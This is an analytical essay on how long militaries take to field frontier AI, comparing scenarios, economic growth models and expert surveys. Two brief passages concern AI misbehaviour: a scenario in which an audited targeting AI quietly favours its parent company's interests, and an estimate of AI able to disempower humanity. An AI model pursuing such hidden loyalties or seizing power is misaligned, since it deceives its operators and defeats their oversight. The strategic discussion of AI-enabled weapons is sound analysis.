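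Cyber weapons come closest to having no minimum fielding time. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate committee that AGI might bring the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). His example was an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyber defences that it made a devastating first strike possible. Such a weapon needs no factory, but it could be fielded quickly and still fail. In *AI 2027*, the President authorises cyberattacks on China's main AI project in February 2027, but they do little damage because China has already cut the project's data centres off from outside networks.

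### Scenarios with slow governments

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, assumes much slower adoption in several of its scenarios. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five futures that begin in mid-2025.

In "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits in 2026. Companies need years to build it into complicated work, because they have to customise it, review its security and train their staff. Defence analysts conclude that it won't give anyone a decisive edge. AI did not stall in 2026, so this scenario is now useful mainly for its view of adoption, which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's.

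In "Big AI", AI keeps getting more capable, but governments are slow to adopt it. AI agents enter ordinary office work in late 2025, and two years later they can handle projects lasting several hours. The US and China both recognise that government institutions will struggle to adopt AI. In late 2028 most governments are still slow adopters, and only a few are experimenting with AI in public services. This implies a delay of more than three years between AI agents entering office work and most governments adopting AI, but the scenario gives no date for when the delay ends.

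In the scenarios "Diplomacy" and "Arms race", AI is good at finding software vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. In "Diplomacy", neither the US nor China sets up an efficient military programme, because of bureaucracy and because defence officials don't know what the companies have built. An audit also finds that an AI system on trial for logistics and targeting favours strategies that benefit its parent company. In one ending, AI-driven cyber weapons and drone programmes begin to alarm American officials only between 2029 and 2031, two to five years after AI becomes good at finding vulnerabilities. The officials still expect a decisive advantage to take up to two more years.

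In "Arms race", the President responds to the same kind of capability with a secret project that joins the three leading AI companies to the government. Drones that work without a network connection become reliable between late 2027 and mid-2028. In one ending, war breaks out in August 2028 and thousands of American drones launch from hidden warehouses near the fighting. A delay of less than a year between reliability and use is believable only if most of the drones already existed and needed only new software.

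In CFG's scenarios, similar AI therefore reaches forces at very different speeds, mostly because of politics. A forecaster could represent this with two fixed delays, a short one for governments that treat AI as an emergency and a long one for those that don't. CFG gives reasons for both delays but doesn't measure either. The long delay already looks doubtful for software, since the real Pentagon knew enough about frontier AI to use it in a war in early 2026. It is more plausible for weapons, whose programmes are still getting slower.

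### The implied delays compared

The delays in the table run from when the AI exists to when leaders or forces have what depends on it. Few end at routine use by ordinary units, so most probably underestimate L.

| Scenario | Capability date | Fielding date | Implied delay | Implied form | Stated justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, advice | December 2027 | December 2027, leaders only | A month or less | Threshold | Agent-5 proves its value to officials |
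| *AI 2027*, weapons | December 2027 | 2029 | 1 to 2 years | Bootstrapping with a floor | Factory conversion about five times as fast as in the Second World War, rivalry, waived rules |
| Davidson and Hadshar | None given | None given | Years for large numbers of weapons | Bootstrapping through factories | Output of today's factories, cost of robots, past falls in production costs |
| Aschenbrenner | By 2030 | Within years | Not stated | Not stated | Comparison with the 1991 Gulf War |
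| Lavelle | None given | None given | Weeks for designs, longer for hardware | Falls to a floor | Intelligence becomes abundant, but laboratories and factories do not |
| CFG, "Big AI" | Late 2025 | After 2028 | More than 3 years | Fixed | Bureaucracy and institutional inertia |
| CFG, "Diplomacy" | Late 2026 | 2029 to 2031 | 2 to 5 years | Fixed | Bureaucracy, officials unaware of what companies have |
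| CFG, "Arms race" | Late 2027 to mid-2028 | August 2028 | Less than 1 year | Fixed, but short | A joint project of government and companies |

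## What economic models and expert forecasts assume

Models of AI and economic growth also include a delay between capability and use, often within the definition of a term such as "can automate". A model might give 2035 as the year in which AI "can automate" half of all work. A military forecaster who uses that date also adopts the model's assumption about how long organisations take to adjust. The best-known growth models assume that organisations adjust within a year or immediately.

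### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. In the simulations, the median time between these two levels of capability was about three years.

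Davidson says the model ignores lags between developing AI and deploying it. However, its definition of what AI can do allows for a delay of up to a year. AI can "readily" automate a task only if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and workflows, and could make them within a year if they prioritised them.

Davidson's definition includes some of the difficulty of deployment in the capability date. Suppose a 2030 model could take over a company's purchasing after three years of custom engineering, while a 2032 model could do it after eight months. Purchasing would become automatable in 2032, because only the later model meets the one-year condition. An army that needs two years for security reviews alone would not meet that condition with either model. A "readily" date for companies is therefore weak evidence of when an army could make the same change,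 and adding a six-year military delay to it would count some of the integration work twice.

The model has a strong feedback loop that runs through research and investment. AI takes over some of the work of improving algorithms and chips, so both improve faster. It also does paid work in the rest of the economy, which raises GDP and leaves more money for training. Larger training runs then produce AI that can do more tasks. With Davidson's best guesses for the inputs, this loop cuts the time between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100% from about twelve years to five. (The three-year median comes from simulations that vary the inputs.) The loop does not shorten the year that the model allows for organisations to adjust.

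In Davidson's model, economic use of AI speeds up only because capability arrives sooner and use follows immediately. In RAND's 2026 study, however, Sarma and colleagues credit the model with formalising the idea that partial automation speeds up later adoption. Davidson's measure ends when AI can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, and Davidson separately guesses that the step to superintelligence would take less than a year. Sarma and colleagues instead say that the model measures the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman AI. Elsewhere, they correctly describe the loop as AI speeding up AI research.

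Leaving out deployment is reasonable for Davidson's question, but the reasons for doing so don't apply to an army. In the accompanying post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects AI to spread through AI research almost as fast as its abilities grow, because regulation matters less there and AI companies have a strong incentive to use their own models.

### A delay that grows during takeoff

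Davidson's guesses outside the model imply a much longer delay. He guesses that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, but that its actual use will take about ten years to go from 20% to over 95% of tasks. The second guess applies only if AI does what its developers intend.

Suppose that organisations start using AI for the first 20% of tasks one year after it can do them. They then reach 95% of tasks in year 11. AI can do all of the tasks by year 3, so during three years of AI progress the delay grows from one year to at least eight for the tasks adopted in year 11.

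The delay probably grows because the tasks change, not because better AI is harder to install. The last tasks are likely to be the ones people are most reluctant to hand over, such as running a government. Command decisions in war would surely be among them. Davidson was not confident in the ten-year figure, and thought superhuman AI might get past many of the barriers.

Davidson also estimated a chance of about 15% that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, which corresponds to about 6% of cognitive tasks, before some AI could disempower humanity. This could happen if capability rose rapidly or if deployment outside the AI companies were slow. In either case, economic statistics would give a military very little warning.

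### GATE

Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE* (2025), works out how investment in AI leads to automation, and how the extra output pays for more investment. The share of tasks that AI can automate is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start, and C is the effective compute behind the best AI. C₀ is the compute at which automation begins to rise, and C₁ is the compute at which AI can do every task. Each tenfold increase in compute between C₀ and C₁ automates the same additional share of tasks. If C₁ is 10,000 times C₀ and nothing is automated at the start, each tenfold increase adds 25 percentage points.

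The equation includes no adoption delay. An imaginary planner decides how much AI to use on each task to maximize the long-run value people get from consumption. The planner might not use AI for a task because running it costs too much. But once AI can do a task, nobody in the model has to approve its use, retrain staff or write new procedures.

*GATE* does make rapid expansion expensive. Adding an amount I to a capital stock K within a year costs

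I + aI² / (2K)

where a is one year by default. At that value, expanding the stock by 10% in a year costs 5% more than the new capital is worth, and doubling it costs 50% more. A similar but steeper penalty applies to computing hardware, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. These penalties limit how much equipment the economy adds each year, so they resemble the time needed to build up a drone force more than the time needed to approve the first drone. Their parameters also stay the same as AI improves. An AI that was brilliant at managing construction would face the same penalties as today's AI.

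GATE's treatment of the cost of running AI comes closer to modeling a delay that depends on capability. In GATE, an AI can do tasks somewhat beyond its training if it uses more computing on each one. If a task calls for ten times as much training as the best AI has had, running the AI on it takes 10 to 100 times the normal amount of computing, depending on a parameter. AI might therefore be able to do the task before using it makes economic sense. The extra computing is no longer needed after one year if effective training compute grows tenfold a year, or after about two years if it grows threefold a year.

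The paper lists many omissions, including regulation that could keep AI out of some occupations, such as law. It also treats manual and cognitive tasks the same way and, by default, assumes that displaced workers move to other tasks immediately. A forecaster who used its automation dates as military fielding dates would be assuming almost no delay, which in the reference case would put the target in year 5 instead of year 11.

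### Weak links

Two Stanford economists reach much slower growth without adding a delay to adoption. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that a firm uses machines for a task whenever

ψ_K / r ≥ ψ_L / w

where ψ_K is what a unit of capital produces on that task and r is what it costs, while ψ_L and w are the same quantities for labour. Firms switch on the day the two sides are equal.

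Growth stays slow because people still do some tasks. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links, since every task is essential and a huge output of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. This limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. They set σ at 0.3.

Davidson and *GATE* use the same kind of production function with higher values. Suppose that AI does an unlimited amount of work on a share f of equally important tasks, and that all workers move to the rest. Total output then rises by a factor of

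(1 / (1 − f))^(1 / (1 − σ))

as long as buildings and machines are not in short supply. The table applies this formula to each model's standard value of σ.

| Share of tasks automated | Davidson, σ = 0.67 | *GATE*, σ = 0.61 | Jones and Tonetti, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 8 times | 5.8 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 345 times | 27 times |

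The models can therefore produce very different output forecasts from the same assumptions about what AI can do and how soon firms use it. Jones and Tonetti, who call their numbers preliminary, expect growth to reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues its historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, they expect growth to explode, but not until around 2060. Both cases include feedback through research, as Davidson's model does. Automation produces new ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation.

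The model assumes that organisations adopt AI as soon as it is profitable, so the 2.5% is not evidence of slow adoption. People keep only the tasks for which machines are still too expensive. The slow growth therefore does not include a fielding delay, which would be additional.

The history of computing shows that a large gain in one input can do little by itself. Jones points out, in an essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. That is almost 27 doublings, yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Similarly, a force's planning software could double in capability many times without helping it fight better if fuel trucks still limited how fast it could move.

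*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this work with another 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is again about how quickly AI becomes able to do more tasks and how much the remaining tasks hold back output. Neither argument depends on how long an organisation takes to start using a system that already works.

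Under Jones and Tonetti's switching rule, people and machines cost the same at the moment of switching, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do, by at least three percentage points a year in the US sectors they studied. If US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. If an army instead switches six years after the costs become equal, and pay and machine prices stay the same, a three-point yearly difference means that machines will by then do about 20% more work per dollar than people. As in the threshold form, delay therefore turns a gradual gain into a jump.

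### What the survey gap can tell us

Expert surveys do not necessarily give a more direct estimate of the delay. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The 69-year gap may not reflect the time that society needs to deploy the technology.

The previous survey, a year earlier, makes it hard to believe that the gap between the medians measures a delay. Sarma and colleagues report that the medians were then 2060 and 2164, 104 years apart. If that gap were a delay, the delay would have fallen by 35 years in one year.

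The questions don't clearly separate capability from use either. RAND's summary says that full automation of labour requires deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. One question asked about tasks and the other about whole occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. Judged on feasibility alone, the two dates should therefore be almost the same. In a later chapter, Sarma and colleagues themselves use the 69-year gap as an example of a framing effect.

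Some respondents may have thought about deployment anyway, since "full automation of labour" brings to mind a world where nobody works. But nobody can tell from the medians how many did. The difference between two medians can also be far from what a typical respondent expects. Suppose that three people answer as follows:

| Respondent | Every task | All labour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years |
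| B | 2047 | 2120 | 73 years |
| C | 2100 | 2116 | 16 years |

The medians of the two date columns are 2047 and 2116, exactly as in the survey, but the median difference is only 16 years.

A better survey would ask each respondent, for example, when some AI will be able to plan a brigade's supplies as well as an experienced officer, and when most brigades in a named army will rely on AI for it. It could then ask how the second date would change if the AI were much more capable, since only that answer would help show the shape of L(x).

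### The dispute over how fast AI will spread

Sarma and colleagues separate disagreement about when AGI will arrive from disagreement about how fast it will diffuse. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The two forecasts would imply a delay of about 15 years between AGI's arrival and a large effect on employment.

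People who expect rapid diffusion argue mainly that later AI systems could solve their own deployment problems, which is also the argument behind the drop-in worker. They also point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that competition between companies and between countries would add to the pressure to adopt AI. They therefore expect the delay L(x) to fall as capability rises.

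Others, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, expect regulation, reorganisation, infrastructure and public opposition to slow AI however capable it is. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. This view comes close to assuming a fixed delay, although it allows the delay to differ between a chatbot and a warship.

RAND's evidence comes mostly from 2023 to 2025. In one experiment, Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 finished more tasks and did them better when the tasks were within its abilities. On a task beyond its abilities, they did substantially worse than colleagues without AI. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A study of the Danish labour market found that AI had almost no overall effect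 up to early 2024.

AI has improved a great deal since these studies, so they are a poor guide to how useful it is now. The METR trial is still a reason not to judge military adoption by asking users whether a tool saves them time. None of the studies can settle the dispute, which is about whether much better AI would spread through organisations faster. Both sides can accept that current AI spreads slowly.

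Sarma and colleagues think the question may remain open until people see far more capable systems run into real barriers. Instead of waiting, they suggest developing a theory of how capable AI would have to be to overcome those barriers. Such a theory would give a value for θ, the threshold in the step form, which no one can yet estimate. They also warn that AI could improve rapidly inside laboratories while the economy barely changes. Outsiders would then not know when the fielding delay had begun.

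### From companies to armies

A military differs from an economy in ways that matter for all of these models. The first is size. The US military's budget of about $1 trillion is less than 1% of the $110 trillion in world output that *GATE* starts from, so the world could automate 95% of its work, measured by value, without automating any task in the US armed forces.

AI can spread through a market without every slow adopter changing its mind, because firms that adopt it can outgrow the others. Suppose that adopters start with a tenth of an industry's output and grow by 20% a year, while the other firms neither adopt AI nor grow. After ten years, the adopters produce about 41% of the output. A battalion that adopts AI early doesn't take over the work of slower battalions, and an army that falls behind doesn't go out of business in peacetime. Military diffusion therefore depends much more on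 persuading or ordering people to change.

Having a single buyer can speed up fielding or block it, because one decision can send a system to every unit or keep it from all of them. An army can also buy a system that would never make a profit if it fears defeat without it. Davidson's definition counts a task as automatable only when automating it is profitable, so an army might automate some tasks before the model predicts that anyone could.

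Jones and Tonetti's switching rule is also hard for an army to follow, because it requires knowing what people and machines each produce, and an army at peace rarely sees how its systems perform in battle. If the chance of a major war is 5% a year, the average wait for one is 20 years, and there is a 36% chance that none occurs in that time. In the reference case, the frontier advances by 40 doublings in 20 years, so most systems would be fielded and replaced without being tested in a major war.

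Technology also normally spreads when firms copy competitors whose success they can see. Secrecy prevents this in militaries, because one command may never hear that a classified system worked well in another. It also leaves forecasters with civilian data, which may lead them to overestimate or underestimate how long armies take to field AI.

In war, an opponent can attack weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, since damage to one link can do great harm. His example is a malicious user who hacks the financial system or a virology laboratory with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering. An army that wants to fight twice as fast has to speed up its fuel and ammunition supply, communications and command together, while an attacker may need to stop only one of them. AI could therefore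 change the military balance through sabotage even if most of the attacker's own forces still work as they did before.

### The implied forms compared

| Model or forecast | What plays the part of the delay | Does it change with AI capability? | Implied form for a single task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model | Up to a year, inside the definition of "readily" | No | Fixed, at most one year |
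| Davidson's guesses about actual use | Resistance, caution and ordinary deployment lags | Grows by about seven years during takeoff, though superhuman AI might shorten it | Growing, with a possible later drop |
| *GATE* | No adoption delay, but costs of rapid expansion and of running AI | Expansion penalties stay fixed, while running costs fall as training grows | Close to zero |
| Jones and Tonetti | No adoption delay, but tasks that stay with people hold back output | More tasks pass to machines as research improves them | Zero once machines are cheaper |
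| Grace and colleagues' survey | A 69-year gap between two medians | The survey didn't ask | None that the medians can show |
| Rapid diffusion, in Sarma and colleagues | Barriers that capable AI helps to remove | Yes | Falling, smoothly or at a threshold |
| Slow diffusion, in Sarma and colleagues | Regulation, reorganisation, infrastructure and opposition | Little or not at all | Fixed |

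## How forecasts change with the form chosen

All the forms start with a six-year delay and use the same frontier, which reaches the target capability in year 5. Depending on the form, that capability reaches military units as early as year 6 or as late as year 11. The table uses the exponential curve for smooth decline and sets the threshold at eight doublings, where the delay falls to one year.

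| Form | Delay for the target | Target in units | Best system in units in year 8 | Largest jump in fielded capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6 years | Year 11 | 4.0 doublings | None |
| Smooth decline | 1.7 years | Year 6.7 | 13.3 doublings | 5 doublings, in year 5.2 |
| Threshold | 1 year | Year 6 | 14.0 doublings | 10 doublings, in year 5 |
| Bootstrapping, new projects only | 6 years | Year 11 | 4.0 doublings | 5 doublings, in year 11.2 |
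| Bootstrapping, all projects | 4.3 years | Year 9.3 | 4.5 doublings | None |

No form puts the target near the average of the forms' dates, which is about year 8.7 if bootstrapping is counted once, at year 11. Depending on the form, units in year 8.7 have AI either about five or about 15 doublings above today's frontier, and the target is ten. An army that planned for the average because it didn't know which form was right would be nearly three years late under the threshold form and more than two years early under a constant delay.

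Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest comparing the models of technological change behind AGI forecasts, instead of averaging the dates, and testing a strategy against each model. They also cite 2024 wargames in which participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Here, the delay between the frontier reaching the target and units having it is one year under one form and six years under another.

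Forecasters can still attach probabilities to the forms. If each of the four has a 25% chance of being right, the chance that units have the target is 50% from year 6.7 until year 11. This is much more useful than "year 8.7" because it shows that an army still waiting in year 8 should expect to wait three more years.

The choice of form matters less for systems that are already quick to field. If the delay is eight weeks, no form can move the date by more than two months. If the delay is twelve years, as for a major weapon, and the floor is one year, the target arrives in year 17 under the constant form, year 7.5 under smooth decline and year 6 under the threshold form.

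### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input and leaves the others at their reference values. Where the floor changes, the initial delay stays at six years.

| Change | Constant | Smooth decline | Threshold | Bootstrapping, new projects | Bootstrapping, all projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 6.7 | 6 | 11 | 9.3 |
| Frontier gains four doublings a year | 8.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
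| Initial delay of four years | 9 | 6.4 | 6 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Floor of two years | 11 | 7.5 | 7 | 11 | 10.0 |
| Each doubling shortens the delay half as much (k = 0.1) | 11 | 7.8 | 6 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Threshold at 14 doublings | 11 | 6.7 | 8 | 11 | 9.3 |

Doubling the frontier's pace brings fielding of the target forward by 2.5 years under the constant, smooth and threshold forms. In all three, the delay depends only on how capable the system is, so it is the same whether the target is invented in year 2.5 or year 5.

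Bootstrapping is different because the loop can't start until today's frontier AI reaches units in year 6, however fast the frontier moves. So even when the loop speeds up all projects, doubling the frontier's pace gets the target AI to units only 1.3 years sooner. The loop saves more time when AI progress is slow. At one doubling a year, the frontier reaches the target in year 10, and by then units have AI four doublings above today's. Units then get the target AI in year 13.2 even if only new projects benefit, compared with year 16 under a constant delay.

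A faster frontier also triples the jump under smooth decline, from five doublings to 15, which a forecaster who looked only at the date of the target would miss. The jump grows because more systems are overtaken before they reach units and each year of skipped progress contains twice as many doublings. If the frontier sped up only in year 0, the systems already in the queue would be less outdated and the jump would be 11 doublings.

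The initial delay matters most under the constant form and bootstrapping. Under the constant form, each year cut from the delay brings the target's fielding date forward by a year. Under bootstrapping, the effect can be larger. If the initial delay is four years instead of six, units already have AI two doublings above today's frontier when the target appears, and fielding the target takes three years, so the two-year cut brings the date forward by three years. Under smooth decline, the same cut brings it forward by only about three months, because better AI would have removed most of those two years anyway.

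Under the smooth form, the floor and the rate of decline affect the forecast much more than the initial delay does. Raising the floor by a year adds ten months to the forecast delay, and halving the rate of decline adds more than a year. Under the threshold form, raising the floor by a year adds a full year, and the position of the threshold matters only if it is above the target.

The most useful measurement depends on the form chosen. Programme records can give the initial delay, which is enough for a constant-delay forecast but nearly irrelevant to a threshold forecast.

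### A rival one year behind

Suppose that a rival's frontier is always one year, or two doublings, behind the leader's. The table shows the leader's resulting advantage in fielded capability.

| Leader's form | Rival's form | Leader has target | Rival has target | Leader's fielded advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Year 11 | Year 12 | Always 2 doublings |
| Smooth | Smooth | Year 6.7 | Year 7.7 | Rises from 2 to 7 in year 5.2, peaks at about 10 in year 6.2, then falls back towards 2 |
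| Threshold | Threshold | Year 6 | Year 7 | 12 doublings from year 5 to year 6, otherwise 2 |
| Constant | Smooth | Year 11 | Year 7.7 | 2 until year 6.2, then the rival leads by 3, rising towards 8 |

With equal constant delays, both armies use six-year-old systems, so the gap between their frontiers simply reappears six years later.

With the same threshold, the leader crosses it in year 4 and fields the new system in year 5. Its fielded capability jumps by ten doublings while the rival is still receiving systems that took six years, which raises the leader's advantage from two doublings to 12. The rival makes the same jump a year later, and the advantage returns to two. If both countries instead follow the bootstrapping form for new projects, the pattern is the same as for two smooth declines, but six years later.

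The height of this temporary advantage hardly depends on the lead at the frontier. If the frontier gains g doublings a year, the delay falls by D years at the threshold, and the rival is a years behind, the advantage is

g(D + a)

and it lasts a years. With a one-year lag, it is 2 × (5 + 1), or 12 doublings. With a three-month lag it is still 10.5 doublings, but for only three months.

Real leads may be about this short. A 2026 article in The Cipher Brief put Chinese open models roughly three to six months behind the best American ones, or about seven months on Epoch AI's estimate. It called such a lead "effectively meaningless" militarily because armies need years to absorb AI. This is right if both countries have long, constant delays, since a seven-month lead then puts the leader only about 1.2 doublings ahead in the field. If the delay collapses at a threshold, the same lead puts the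 leader 11 doublings ahead for about seven months. The article also quotes Aaron Estes, a former intelligence official, who thinks that speed of deployment matters more than model quality once models are good enough.

If the two sides' delays follow different forms, the side that invents a capability first can field it second. In the last row of the table, the rival's frontier reaches the target in year 6 and its delay is 1.7 years, so its units have the capability in year 7.7. The leader invents it earlier but takes six years to field it, so it would need a frontier lead of more than 4.3 years to field it first.

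The order can also reverse if both countries have a threshold but the rival's is lower, perhaps because its databases are easier for AI to use. If the rival's threshold is four doublings instead of eight, it jumps in year 4, a year before the leader, and is eight doublings ahead during that year.

### What could reverse these results

These comparisons count only the best AI that units use, and an army with better AI can still have too little equipment. MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* describes a January 2026 RAND study that treats quantity against quality as one of four basic contests in war. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* reports an example from that study in which 950 cheap drones defeat a force of individually better ones.

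The usual mathematics for weighing quality against numbers comes from Frederick Lanchester, who worked during the First World War. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) describes his two kinds of law. Under the square law, which applies where soldiers or machines fire directly at each other, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of their number, because a larger force does more damage and also spreads out the enemy's fire. Under the linear law, which applies to indirect fire, strength rises only in proportion to number. To match 950 cheap drones, 100 better ones would each have to be about 90 times as effective under the square law, but only 9.5 times as effective under the linear law.

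The value of a 12-doubling advantage therefore depends on how much each doubling improves a weapon. If each doubling makes a drone 10% more effective, 12 doublings make it about three times as effective, and under the square law a rival can match the leader with 1.8 times as many drones. If each doubling adds 50%, the rival needs about 11 times as many. No one has measured the gain per doubling, and it surely differs between a drone and a supply depot. The advantage could disappear entirely if the leader has only a year to use it and its factories can equip only a few units in that time.

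Countermeasures can remove an advantage even faster. *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2024) describes how both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links that remotely piloted drones need to operate. AI on board a drone could make jamming less effective, but AI that runs in a distant data centre depends on a link just as a remote pilot does. The Cipher Brief reports that most military AI systems need an internet connection, and that the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud. In the threshold example, if the rival cuts the link in year 5 and the leader's units fall back on the AI they had just before the jump, the advantage drops from 12 doublings to two.

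Copying can change both the lead at the frontier and the delay. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and by copying the leader. If the leader advances at speed v, the follower's own research adds a speed of s, and copying closes the gap at a rate δ, then the gap settles at

G = (v − s)/δ

Suppose the leader gains two doublings a year, the rival could gain one without copying, and δ is 0.5 a year. The gap settles at two doublings, as in the example above, which puts the rival one year behind. If the leader's pace doubles and nothing else changes, the gap settles at six doublings, or a year and a half at the new pace. Keeping the rival exactly one year behind is therefore also an assumption.

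In Gan's example, a follower starts six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from copying. Copying slows as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. These figures come from an assumed scenario, not from measurements of any country's copying.

A rival that stole a model would still have to put it into service. If a rival with the same constant delay stole every model on the day the leader finished it, both countries would field the target in year 11. Copying fielding methods could save more time. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already trade battlefield lessons and develop systems together, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). If such lessons let the rival field its first system above the threshold in six months instead of a year, the leader's 12-doubling advantage would last half as long.

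Finally, the most capable AI may not matter most. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a small model that helps a cheap munition hit its target can have more strategic impact than a far stronger general model used for something harmless. In the reference case, y could then be ten doublings higher in one army's headquarters while the other army does better at the front. The date when units get the target is a forecast of what they can use, but only weak evidence of who would win.

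### Published sensitivity analyses

No published forecast appears to vary military fielding delay and report how its dates change. The closest test concerns delay inside AI research. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, start from a model in which AI does all the research that improves AI. For suitable parameters, progress becomes infinite at a finite date, which with their illustrative numbers is about 17 months away. They then suppose that an improvement helps with research only after a deployment delay of D months:

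dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) × (k A(t − D))^λ

A is the quality of the software, λ measures how much extra research labour helps, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c and k are constants.

Any fixed delay, however short, removes the infinity, because the AI doing the research is already fixed within each period of length D and can make only finite progress. Growth is still very fast. With a three-month delay, the number of doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, and with a one-month delay it doubles about every two months. The result holds only if all the feedback passes through the delay. A floor has a similar effect in the bootstrapping form.

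Gan's paper also considers a delay in restarting AI development after a pause. It models how long two countries can keep an agreement to pause before secret cheating becomes worthwhile. In its example, the agreement holds until month 18.9 if the leader can restart its programme as soon as it detects cheating. The formula also allows for a slower restart. With a three-month delay, the agreement would fail before month 12, because growing computing power already makes it easier for a cheating follower to catch up.

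Other tests vary something else. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the inputs to Davidson's takeoff model and includes results from 10,000 random combinations of them, but that model has no deployment lag. *GATE* compares two extreme assumptions, that workers whom AI replaces move smoothly to other tasks and that they leave the labour force for good. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) calculates a lag between when AGI could do nearly all work and when firms have adopted it, but only as an illustration for one set of parameters.

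Sarma and colleagues call for transparent sensitivity analyses of influential AI forecasts. For a scenario with military consequences, a minimal analysis would keep the AI dates fixed and recalculate the fielding dates under each form, with separate delays for software and weapons.
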